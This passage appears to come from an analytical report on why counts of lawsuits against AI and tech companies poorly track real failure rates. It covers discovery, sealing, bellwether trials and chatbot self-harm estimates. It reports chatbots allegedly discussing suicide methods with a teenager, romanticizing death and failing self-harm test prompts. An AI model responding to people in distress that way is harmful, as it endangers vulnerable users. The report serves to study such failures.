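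Character.AI's bankruptcy doesn't show how much the suits cost. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*), and the company had also struggled to earn revenue (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A Chapter 11 filing normally halts other suits against a company, so anyone with a similar claim who hadn't settled will probably have to pursue it in bankruptcy court.

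| Question | What the public learned | What a court decided |
|---|---|---|
| What did the chatbots write to Garcia's son? | The excerpts that Garcia put in her complaint | Nothing |
| Did the app cause his death? | Garcia's allegation that it did, and that a therapist had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder | Nothing |
| Did the defendants know of the danger? | An allegation that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot on safety grounds | Nothing |
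| Is the app a product? | Both sides' legal arguments | Yes, for claims about design defects, according to one trial judge |
| Is chatbot output protected speech? | Both sides' legal arguments | Left open |
| How often did the chatbots harm other users? | Other families' accounts | Nothing |
| How much did the families receive? | Nothing on the docket | No public ruling |

As of October 25, 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to Moen. Moen's sources, federal dockets and attorneys general's websites, could miss a state court ruling, though a first verdict of this kind would have been major news. The lack of a verdict is weak evidence that chatbots are safe, because the cases have either settled or not reached trial. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026) counted the suits pending against OpenAI alone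 in September. Florida and at least six other states have also sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, and no court had ruled on those suits by late October.

### What came out at the Tesla trial

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a T-intersection and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had dropped his phone and was looking for it with his foot on the accelerator.

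In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a crash involving Autopilot. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. The 33% is the share of blame the jury assigned to Tesla for that one crash, not a failure rate for Autopilot.

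The trial also revealed data that Tesla had said it didn't have. Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" containing video and sensor data. The *Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered the snapshot from the car's computer, and that Tesla later found a copy on its servers. Tesla denied hiding the data deliberately. The plaintiffs used it to argue that the car's cameras had picked up the obstacle before the crash. A crash report would have shown that Autopilot was on, but not what the system had detected.

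The jury might never have seen any of this. According to the plaintiffs, Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million a few months before the verdict. Tesla may have thought it had a good defense, since the driver admitted looking away. It has settled other Autopilot cases on confidential terms. In April 2024, just before trial, it settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in a 2018 crash in California. In September 2025, weeks after the Miami verdict, it settled two more California suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old boy.

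Tesla said it would appeal the *Benavides* verdict, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to set it aside. Even if Tesla won an appeal, the trial testimony and exhibits would remain available.

### How evidence drops out of public view

Evidence held by a company may never reach the public. The company can refuse to hand it over, a protective order can stop the other side from sharing it, a judge can seal it, or a settlement can end the case before anyone presents the evidence.

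#### Objections to handing over evidence

In discovery, a party can object that the other side doesn't need the material, or that producing it would be too costly or harmful. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes how the two objections work together. A plaintiff often needs inside information to justify a request, and the company can withhold that information until the plaintiff does so.

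Cen and colleagues' clearest numbers come from disputes over TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a DNA sample contains a particular person's DNA. Defendants in criminal cases have asked to inspect its source code, which its developer treats as a trade secret. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 disputes they found. In one California case, the court reasoned that published articles and patents already explained the method. But two programs that use the same published method can still treat a borderline sample differently, and only the code would show how.

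A New Jersey appeals court took the opposite view in *State v. Pickett*. TrueAllele's developer wrote or co-wrote six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered as proof that the program worked. The court thought it circular to use evidence that came mostly from the program's seller as a reason to deny an independent test.

Companies also object on grounds of privacy and burden. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI opposed handing over users' conversations, arguing that this would violate their privacy. It did let the newspapers' lawyers search its training data on two computers it had set up for them. After the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, the programs and results on one machine disappeared, and each side blamed the other. The newspapers then asked OpenAI to confirm or deny a long list of statements about the data, and OpenAI objected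 that this amounted to nearly 500 million separate requests.

Sometimes the evidence no longer exists. A developer may have replaced the model that gave the harmful answer. In a Canadian immigration case that Cen and colleagues describe, officials used software that displayed applicants' details in spreadsheets that were deleted every day.

Cen and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate recurring arguments, so the cases can't show how often companies succeed in withholding evidence. Even the TrueAllele figure covers only one program in criminal courts. They also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A plaintiff who is refused the model's code might learn as much from internal test results or from supervised tests on the model.

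#### Protective orders and sealing

A *protective order* lets a company hand over sensitive documents on the condition that the other side use them only for the lawsuit. Both sides often agree to one because it avoids arguments over each document. The order may also require the plaintiff's lawyers to return or destroy the documents when the case ends. If the documents include test results showing that a chatbot often encourages self-harm, those lawyers may be unable to warn other families.

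*Sealing* prevents the public from reading documents filed with the court, though the judge still can. Judges are supposed to weigh the public's interest before they seal anything, but Reuters found in 2019 that they often gave no sign of having done so. Reuters examined 115 of the largest groups of federal product-liability suits from the previous 20 years. In about half of them, judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety, and in 85% of those they had given no explanation. These were mass cases about drugs, vehicles and other products that had injured many people, where the argument for openness is unusually strong, so the figures may not hold for a suit by one family.

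Companies sometimes have a legitimate reason for secrecy. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a transcript contains the teenager's private thoughts, and the family may want it sealed as much as the company does. But Doe (2025), a parent, testified in the Senate that Character Technologies was fighting to keep their family's lawsuit "out of public view".

#### Settlement at the last moment

A settlement can keep evidence out of public view even if the plaintiffs have already obtained it. In November 2026, Snap settled with two people who said its app had harmed children's mental health. The deals ended a Los Angeles trial during jury selection, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. The trial would have been the second in a series of test trials that help the two sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth.

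Cen and colleagues observe that when courts have forced companies to disclose evidence, clear flaws in the AI system have often led to settlements. If that is the usual pattern, the most damaging documents are among the least likely to reach a public trial. Finding few damaging documents in public trial records would then be weak evidence that few existed.

### What discovery can uncover

Despite these obstacles, discovery can produce evidence that outsiders cannot get any other way. The best example in Cen and colleagues' review is the Forensic Statistical Tool, a DNA program that New York City's medical examiner used in criminal cases. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the city to give the defense its source code. An expert examined the code and found that the program discarded some of the DNA data, which could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty. The published descriptions of the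 method had not mentioned this step. A protective order kept the code from the public until 2017, when the judge lifted the order at the request of the news organization ProPublica.

The finding also helped later defendants. In *Pickett*, the defense cited the hidden flaw in the New York program as a reason to inspect TrueAllele, which uses a similar method, and the court agreed. Without the earlier order, the defense would have found it much harder to show that a published method could differ from the working code.

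Discovery might yield a failure rate. In the *New York Times* case, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The newspapers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. An expert could estimate a failure rate from a large enough sample of ordinary conversations, but not from a single user's chat history. A sample like this could also help measure other failures, but the newspapers' lawyers may use it only for their own case.

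#### What hospitals and police departments learned from being sued

The law professor Joanna Schwartz has studied whether organizations learn from the lawsuits against them. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), she surveyed risk management and patient safety staff at hospitals across the United States and interviewed 35 people in such jobs. More than 95% of the hospitals used information from lawsuits in their safety work. Staff said that lawsuits revealed errors their own reporting systems had missed, especially wrong diagnoses discovered only after the patient had gone home. The case files also contained more detail than an internal report.

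Schwartz found something similar in *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (2012), a study of a few US police departments that review the suits against them. Some suits contained allegations that nobody had reported as a complaint. Testimony and documents from closed cases also exposed gaps in the departments' own investigations. But in *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* (2010), Schwartz had found that most police departments made little effort to collect or study information from lawsuits.

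The hospital study relies on what staff said was useful. It didn't measure whether hospitals that studied lawsuits injured fewer patients, and risk managers may favor a process they run. Still, staff found the suits informative even though their own employers were being sued.

Unlike a hospital, an AI developer already has a record of what its product did. But it may hold billions of conversations, and it can't tell from the text alone what happened to a user afterwards. A family's complaint connects a particular conversation to a death, which gives the developer a reason to read that conversation and look for others like it. That connection is probably the main thing a developer can learn from a suit but not from its own logs.

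### Plaintiffs choose the excerpts

A plaintiff's lawyer will naturally quote the worst messages. In *Garcia*, the judge reproduced three exchanges between the boy and the chatbots. His mother had highlighted two of them as examples in her complaint, and the third was his last conversation. By then he had used the app for more than ten months.

Even a chatbot with a very low failure rate can send a few dangerous messages to someone who uses it enough. Suppose a user receives 100 messages a day for 300 days, or 30,000 in total. If the chatbot writes something dangerous once in 10,000 messages, the user will receive about three dangerous messages. If it does so once in 100, the user will receive about 300, and the user's lawyer may still quote only the worst three. The two complaints could look the same, although one chatbot fails 100 times as often as the other.

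The parents of a 16-year-old filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in 2025 after his suicide. Their complaint quoted ChatGPT discussing suicide methods with him. That November, OpenAI replied that the parents had quoted the chats selectively and that ChatGPT had directed their son to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, but OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so the public can't check how typical the quoted messages were.

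The complaint also alleged that OpenAI's own monitoring system had flagged 377 of the boy's messages for self-harm, which selective quotation can't explain. If discovery confirmed that number, we would know that the company's software could detect the danger and that the conversations continued anyway. That would be useful evidence about how the safeguards worked, even if most of ChatGPT's replies were harmless.

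Statistics in complaints need the same care. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, patients allege that an insurer used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off their care. Cen and colleagues mention public reports of a roughly 90% error rate. The complaint bases that figure on appeals: more than 90% of the denials that patients challenged were reversed, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Those who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the error rate among all denials could be far below 90%.

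Full transcripts would show how often a chatbot failed one particular user, but that user is in the record because something went wrong. The rate for a typical user could be much lower.

### Does fear of lawsuits stop companies from recording incidents?

Litigation can also reduce the amount of evidence that exists. McGregor (2026) argues this in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, drawing on eight years of running the AI Incident Database. McGregor had hoped that companies would contribute records of their own failures, but they mostly haven't. The companies that understand a failure best have a reason not to write about it, because a detailed account that could help engineers prevent a repeat could also help a plaintiff's lawyer prove that the company knew about the danger.

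That reason may be getting stronger. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar suits pending. McGregor expects courts to treat AI systems as products too. Many companies do keep user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without labeling anything a harm.

McGregor's explanation is plausible, but companies might stay silent even without the threat of lawsuits. Publicizing a failure is embarrassing and takes staff time, and in most cases no law requires it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the involved companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. This is consistent with McGregor's account, but also with companies keeping thorough internal records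 and not publishing them.

Another of their results suggests that liability can encourage some kinds of disclosure. Public companies must tell investors about risks that could seriously affect the business, and a harm is more likely to be that serious if the victims can sue. The filings had mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that no single person can hold a company to account for harms to society as a whole. Lawsuits can't explain the whole gap, because system failures also hurt the company directly.

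These disclosures contain little that a safety researcher could use. Almost half of the valid matches depended on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, and companies revised their filings to address only about 1% of incidents. A company that fears lawsuits may well publish a broad warning that its AI could cause harm, since the warning can help its defense, while avoiding a detailed record of any particular case that can help the plaintiff.

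Schwartz's hospital study is the best evidence against the strongest form of McGregor's claim. Despite constant malpractice suits, American hospitals kept recording and studying errors, and many became more open with patients about them. But hospitals also have legal protection that makes this easier. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, plaintiffs generally can't obtain the reports that hospitals prepare for outside patient-safety organizations. Aviation, which McGregor holds up as a model, has a similar protection. Plaintiffs can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages.

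McGregor recommends that in-house lawyers at AI companies help turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This might lead companies to record more failures, but it could also keep those records out of discovery, so outsiders would see less of what the company knew. The hospital law partly avoids this problem because it doesn't cover the patient's original medical record, which a plaintiff can still obtain. A similar rule for AI could protect a company's analysis of an incident while leaving the chat logs open to discovery.

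## Why lawsuit counts change when failure rates do not

The number of lawsuits over a product can rise sharply even if the product fails no more often than before. News of one suit may prompt people with old injuries to sue, and a few lawyers can file many suits at once. Lawsuits are also slow, so this year's suits may concern a version that its maker has already withdrawn.

### Publicity and recruitment

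In Eisenberg and Farber's model, a better chance of winning makes more people willing to sue. In the earlier example, people with a 30% chance of winning $200,000 sued if their costs were below $60,000, and 2.3% of the group whose costs varied less did so. Suppose someone else then wins a similar case, and everyone now puts their own chance at 40%. The cutoff rises to $80,000 and 16% of that group sue, so the number of suits rises about sevenfold with no new injuries. In the group whose costs varied more, the share would only about double, from 16% to 31%.

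#### The social media verdict

On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who used their platforms as a child. The verdict came a day after another in New Mexico, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the trial judge later refused to overturn the $6 million Los Angeles award.

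Thousands of similar suits were already pending in state and federal courts. The federal ones are easier to track because the courts publish regular counts. The table compares the August totals in the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026) with the panel's earlier counts for November 2025 and January, March and June 2026.

| Period | Federal suits added | Average per month |
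|---|---|---|
| November 3 to January 5 | 71 | 34 |
| January 5 to March 2 | 165 | 90 |
| March 2 to June 1 (includes the verdict) | 264 | 88 |
| June 1 to August 3 | 473 | 229 |

The monthly pace of new lawsuits rose almost sevenfold in nine months. The platforms can't have become seven times as harmful in that time, especially because the injuries in these suits typically developed over years.

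It is harder to say how much of the rise came from the verdict. The pace of filings had already more than doubled before March, perhaps because people expected a trial, and it didn't increase again until June. A delay of two or three months is plausible, since lawyers need time to find clients and check their records. But filings in a separate group of federal suits, over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, sped up by about as much that summer, so something other than the social media verdict may have encouraged both.

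#### Advertising for clients

Lawsuit counts can also rise because lawyers advertise for clients. Bayer, which sells the weedkiller Roundup, faced 18,400 suits over it in July 2019 and 42,700 by October 11, according to Fortune (2019). Most plaintiffs claimed Roundup had given them cancer, which takes years to develop, so a change in the product could not explain the jump. Bayer's chief executive blamed advertising by plaintiffs' lawyers. The company said spending on those ads had risen from $6 million to $51 million in a quarter.

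Bayer had an obvious interest in that explanation. Agri-Pulse points out that plaintiffs had also won three jury awards totaling more than $2 billion. The awards could have attracted new plaintiffs directly, and they would also have made advertising more worthwhile, so it is hard to separate the effect of the awards from that of the advertising.

### Stimulated reporting in drug safety

Drug regulators have a similar problem, which they call *stimulated reporting*. Publicity about a side effect leads more patients, doctors and lawyers to report it, whether or not it has become more common.

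MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, measured how news coverage affected reports of side effects in New Zealand. In 2017 the government's drug-buying agency switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Newspapers covered some patients' complaints in early 2018, and television news covered them from September to November.

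| Period | Average reports per month |
|---|---|
| Before any coverage | 6 |
| During newspaper coverage | 25.5 |
| During television coverage | 79.25 |

Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television stories mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. Total reports fell back to about their original level after each round of coverage. The average for the television period is imprecise because the monthly numbers varied widely, but the increase was large.

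Reports rose thirteenfold without any change in the drug. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the *nocebo effect*, in which people who expect side effects are more likely to experience them or to blame the drug for ordinary symptoms. Some patients may instead have learned from the news that they could report a problem they already had. If so, the higher count could be closer to the truth, because patients and doctors normally report only a small fraction of side effects.

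#### When the reports come from lawyers

The New Zealand study concerns news coverage, but lawsuits can have the same effect. *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 years of reports to the FDA about an acne drug. Lawyers had submitted 85% of the 5,278 reports of inflammatory bowel disease. About 86% of these reports dated from 2009 to 2014, when patients were suing the drug's manufacturers. Since 2018 there have been fewer than ten a year.

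The odds that an adverse-event report mentioned inflammatory bowel disease were 579 times as high for the acne drug isotretinoin as for other drugs. Yet large studies that compared patients on isotretinoin with similar acne patients who weren't taking it found no increase in risk. Lawsuits therefore seem to have produced thousands of reports of a side effect that the drug probably doesn't have.

Chen and colleagues found the same association in a European database. This is weak confirmation, because 63% of that database's isotretinoin reports came from outside the European Economic Area, and many may describe the same American patients.

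Removing reports by lawyers doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, lawyers had submitted 84.5% of the 7,027 reports of bone death in people taking tenofovir, an antiviral drug. The odds of bone death appearing in a report were 158 times as high for tenofovir as for other drugs, but only about six times as high in reports from health professionals. According to the study, some people recruited by lawyers report as ordinary consumers, so a filter for lawyers misses them. The smaller excess could still come from a real side effect.

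Some evidence also counts against a simple link with advertising. *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?* (Tippett and Chen, 2020) compared 412,901 adverse event reports to the FDA with the volume of television advertising for lawsuits over the same drugs. It found no significant relationship over one year. Reports did rise with news coverage, Google searches and the FDA's own safety announcements. But the advertisements ask viewers to call a law firm, so they could increase lawsuits without increasing reports to the FDA.

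There is strong evidence that publicity raises counts, but mixed evidence that advertising alone does. Suing takes far more effort than reporting a side effect, so we can't use the thirteenfold rise in reports in New Zealand to forecast lawsuits over AI.

### Thirteen complaints in two days

On October 13 and 14, 2026, plaintiffs filed 13 complaints against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, trace them to three sources:

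- Eight state attorneys general sued separately, but they coordinated their suits and shared the same lawyers. Large passages of the complaints are identical.
- Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, filed four suits with other law firms on behalf of individuals. It had already filed a dozen against OpenAI.
- A mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over the collection of children's data.

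The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about its products, especially to parents. If all eight complaints describe the same incident, that still counts as one incident, and a mistake in a shared passage would appear in every complaint that contains it. The timing of the lawsuits may also have little to do with ChatGPT. Many of the claims resemble those that states settled with Meta in August, and Bernard and Hendrix suggest that settlement encouraged the attorneys general to sue again.

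The four individual suits are less repetitive because each alleges an injury to a different person. One is about a 15-year-old boy who died by suicide after about three months of conversations with ChatGPT, and two are about adults who say it caused their psychosis, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). But the same group selected the cases and decided when to file them, so their number and timing depend partly on its staff and strategy.

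Filing in batches also makes counts more erratic. If 13 suits arrived independently, the usual random variation in the count would be about √13, or 3.6. If they arrived in independent batches of eight, four and one, it would be about √(8² + 4² + 1²), or 9. A jump from five suits one week to 13 the next might therefore look like a trend if suits are assumed to arrive independently, but could easily be chance if they arrive in batches.

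### Coordinated proceedings and test trials

When many people sue over the same product, courts often assign the suits to one judge. In federal court this is called *multidistrict litigation*. The judge manages discovery and rules on shared legal questions, but each suit remains a separate case. California's state courts have used a similar procedure to group many of the ChatGPT suits. Tech Justice Law expects three of its new cases to join them.

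Coordinating lawsuits makes it cheaper to sue, because a new plaintiff can often rely on evidence that earlier plaintiffs obtained. In Eisenberg and Farber's terms, more people's costs then fall below the cutoff for filing suit. The federal social media proceeding started with more than two dozen suits, according to Law Street Media's *JPML*, and had taken in 3,312 by August 2026.

A few products can dominate a count of lawsuits. The 162 active federal proceedings in the August report had received 714,508 suits over their lifetimes, and 391,225 of those, or 55%, concerned one model of 3M earplug. Ranking products by number of suits would mostly show which ones had a mass proceeding.

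#### Why test cases need not be typical

No court can hold thousands of trials, so the judge and lawyers usually choose a few test cases, called *bellwethers*, to try first. The Los Angeles verdict came from the first of at least nine planned bellwethers, according to Verus' *Latest Developments in Social Media Addiction Litigation*.

Each side often nominates some of the cases for trial, and it has good reason to pick those it expects to win. The cases would be representative if the judge instead drew them at random and every one went to trial. Suppose 1,000 people sue a chatbot developer and 200 of them have strong claims. If the plaintiffs' lawyers nominate five strong claims and the developer nominates five weak ones, plaintiffs win about half of the ten trials. The result would be the same if 800 of the 1,000 had strong claims, because the lawyers could still nominate five of each.

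Settlements then change the sample again. If the developer settled the five strong cases just before trial, plaintiffs would lose all the trials that remained. In the second Los Angeles bellwether, Meta settled during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap's last-minute settlements then ended the trial. A defendant with a strong case can also settle to avoid a verdict, so the settlements alone don't show how strong the plaintiffs' claims were.

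Even a representative case may be a poor guide to the others. When a lawyer for the second and third Los Angeles plaintiffs asked to combine their trials, a Meta lawyer replied that they were "fundamentally different cases", according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*. Meta had a tactical reason to object, but users of the same app can differ in age, medical history and what they saw on it. Users of a chatbot differ even more, because each has a different conversation.

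### The model has often gone by the time a court rules

AI developers replace their models much faster than courts resolve cases. The table compares the dates of two suits against OpenAI with the dates when the models involved were available in ChatGPT. The journalist in *Walters* used ChatGPT when it offered both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the table gives dates for both.

| | *Walters v. OpenAI* | *Raine v. OpenAI* |
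|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Added to ChatGPT | November 2022 or March 2023 | May 2024 |
| Alleged harm | May 2023 | April 2025 |
| Lawsuit filed | June 2023 | August 2025 |
| Removed from ChatGPT for most users | July 2024 or April 2025 | February 2026 |
| Outcome | OpenAI won in May 2025 | No verdict by late October 2026 |

Whichever model wrote the false accusation against Walters, OpenAI had removed it from ChatGPT before the judge ruled. It had also removed GPT-4o before any verdict in *Raine*. The coordinated California suits concern GPT-4o too. Tech Justice Law expected to add more cases to them in October 2026, eight months after most ChatGPT users lost access to the model. Developers could use some of these models for longer through OpenAI's API, but the plaintiffs' complaints are about ChatGPT.

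A product can also change without a new model. Garcia's son died in February 2024, and she and Character Technologies announced a settlement in January 2026. By then the company had barred users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters, so a verdict would have concerned a kind of chat that users his age could no longer have.

Large coordinated proceedings can take even longer. According to AEI, the defendants' request for summary judgment was still pending about 38 months after the first federal social media suits were brought together before one judge.

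An old case can still be useful evidence about a developer's practices, such as how it tests models before release, because those may change more slowly than the models. But it is poor evidence of the current failure rate, which could be higher or lower than the old one.

#### How delay distorts a trend

Because of the delay between a harm and a lawsuit, people can keep filing suits for years after a developer has fixed a problem. A new problem may not appear in court records until long after it began.

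When use is growing quickly, the delay between a failure and the resulting lawsuit can also make AI look safer than it is. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, built a rough index of advanced AI use, which rose about 19-fold from 2023 to 2025, or 4.4-fold a year. Lawsuits involving the technology only roughly tripled over that period. If people typically sue a year after the failure, most suits filed in 2025 came from use in 2024. Dividing them by use in 2025 would understate the number of suits per use by a factor of 4.4.

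Trout and colleagues recognize that the number of lawsuits depends on how the legal market responds to AI as well as on how much harm AI causes. Sorting suits by the date of the alleged harm would correct for much of the delay between harm and lawsuit, but the most recent years would always look safer than they were because many people harmed in those years would not have sued yet.

### Three times the suits at half the failure rate

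Model A in the earlier example had 100 million conversations and ten suits. Suppose that the next year its use doubles, its developer halves the failure rate, and a widely reported verdict makes each failure three times as likely to lead to a suit.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 200 million | × 2 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | × 0.5 |
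| Failures | 1,000 | 1,000 | × 1 |
| Chance that a failure leads to a suit | 1 in 100 | 3 in 100 | × 3 |
| Suits | 10 | 30 | × 3 |

For simplicity, the example assumes that people sue in the same year as the failure and that every suit has a real failure behind it. The change in suits is then the product of the other changes:

2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3

The model fails half as often as before, but lawsuits per 100 million conversations rise from 10 to 15. Someone who adjusted for the growth in use would therefore still conclude that the model had become 50% worse.

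## Lawsuit counts compared with measured rates

Researchers have measured failure rates without relying on court cases in at least three areas: chatbot conversations about suicide, driverless cars and AI-written legal citations. Court cases are a poor guide to the measured rates in all three, but for different reasons.

### Chatbots and self-harm

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) lists 13 product liability suits filed against AI companies by November 7, 2025. Eight were against OpenAI and five against Character.AI and Google. Seven of the 13 were filed on a single day.

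In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI into one proceeding, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December 1 the group had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI also faces suits outside that group, and Dupré had already counted more than 50 in September.

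The proceeding began with suits over GPT-4o, but at least one newer case concerns conversations from March and April 2026, after most users had lost access to that model. In that case, a Lebanese father alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death in conversations with his 15-year-old son.

#### Distress, bad responses and injuries

To compare these suits with a failure rate, we need to separate how often the chatbot responds badly to users in distress, which is the failure rate, from how many users are in distress and how often a bad response leads to an injury.

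OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Platformer calculated that this was about 1.2 million people a week, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. In February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in *An update on our mental health-related work*. If the share had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would have been having such conversations.

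Many of these people were probably suicidal before they opened the app. The 0.15% would be the same however well or badly ChatGPT answered them.

The best public evidence for the second number comes from OpenAI's own tests. ChatGPT's responses to suicide-related test prompts followed the company's rules 77% of the time before an October 2025 update and 91% afterwards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives scores for the August and October versions of GPT-5 on other self-harm tests. The table shows all these scores as failure rates.

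| Test | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide-related prompts | 23% | 9% |
| User expresses intent to self-harm | 13% | 7% |
| User seeks instructions for self-harm | 20% | 11% |

After the update, the failure rate fell by two-fifths to three-fifths, depending on the test. The rates before the update varied more across tests, from 13% to 23%, so it makes little sense to speak of a single rate at which ChatGPT responds badly. The tests also used difficult conversations rather than ordinary ones, and the versions from before and after the update are both now more than a year old.

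The largest improvement was on a test of other mental health conversations, where the failure rate fell from 73% to 7%. OpenAI had not yet built that test when it released the August version, so for a while people were using a model with a very high failure rate on such conversations, and the company had no score that showed it.

The third number, injuries caused by bad responses, is unknown. A rough calculation shows why it is hard to estimate. About 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users at the end of 2025. About 18% of them were American, a number equal to 45% of the US population. If those American users had an average risk of suicide, about 22,000 would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone.

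A person's use of ChatGPT before their death is therefore almost no evidence that it contributed. Lawyers need the transcript to make that case. But ChatGPT could also be doing far more harm, or good, than the lawsuits suggest. A 1% change in suicides among its users, in either direction, would be about 220 deaths a year, too few to detect against the normal variation in national figures.

#### How Mengesha and colleagues estimated the trend

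Mengesha and colleagues start their estimates from a *monitoring question*, which specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the danger, which event to count and over what period. Here the event was a conversation in which a chatbot encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them, and the period was a year. They therefore call a bad response "harm" whether or not anyone was hurt.

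The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, using the best evidence available. Ideally, one authoritative source provides each figure, as official filings do for vehicle crashes. If none does, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. For self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues had to combine partial sources for both harm and exposure.

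##### Incident counts as a lower bound

They used incident databases only to set a minimum, because the true number of bad responses can't be lower than the number on record. Even this was harder than it sounds. The AI Incident Database's two matching entries for 2024 were both about individual suicides, but its twelve for 2025 were more mixed:

- six about individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts
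- three about safety tests in which a chatbot had responded badly
- three about general patterns, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association

One pattern entry concerned OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Because an entry can cover many events, a language model estimated the number in each. The estimated count rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, and two pattern entries accounted for nearly all of the increase.

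A second database, run by the OECD, had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The OECD's software groups news articles in four-day windows, so it can record one death several times if newspapers return to the story later, as they may at several points in a lawsuit.

These minimums had almost no effect on the final result, because the main estimates were in the millions.

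##### The main estimate

Mengesha and colleagues built the main estimate month by month. For January 2024, the steps were roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users, of whom about 18%, or 25 million, were in the United States.
2. ChatGPT received about 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots, so all of them together had about 34 million weekly US users.
3. If 0.15% of those users sought support over suicidal thoughts each week, there were about 220,000 such conversations in the month.
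4. If chatbots responded badly in 60% of them, there were about 130,000 bad conversations.

Adding up the months gives the annual totals mentioned earlier. Harm grew by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell to 1.7 ÷ 3, or a little over half its earlier level. (The paper prints this division upside down, but its answer of 0.55 is right.)

The last step sorts the result into one of four categories. A problem is *escalating* if both exposure and harm per exposure are rising, and *receding* if both are falling. It is *mitigating* if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, and *concentrating* if exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising. Chatbots and self-harm fell into the mitigating category, even though the estimated number of bad conversations had risen by two-thirds.

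To test how robust this was, Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation in which each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The earlier figure of a 59% chance that the problem is mitigating comes from this simulation. Most of the remaining runs were unclassifiable, and the two error factors were rough guesses.

##### How far to trust it

The 0.15% comes from a single OpenAI estimate in October 2025, and the calculation applies it to every month of both years. The calculated growth in exposure therefore reflects only growth in the number of users. If people also became more willing to confide in chatbots over that time, as seems likely, exposure more than tripled.

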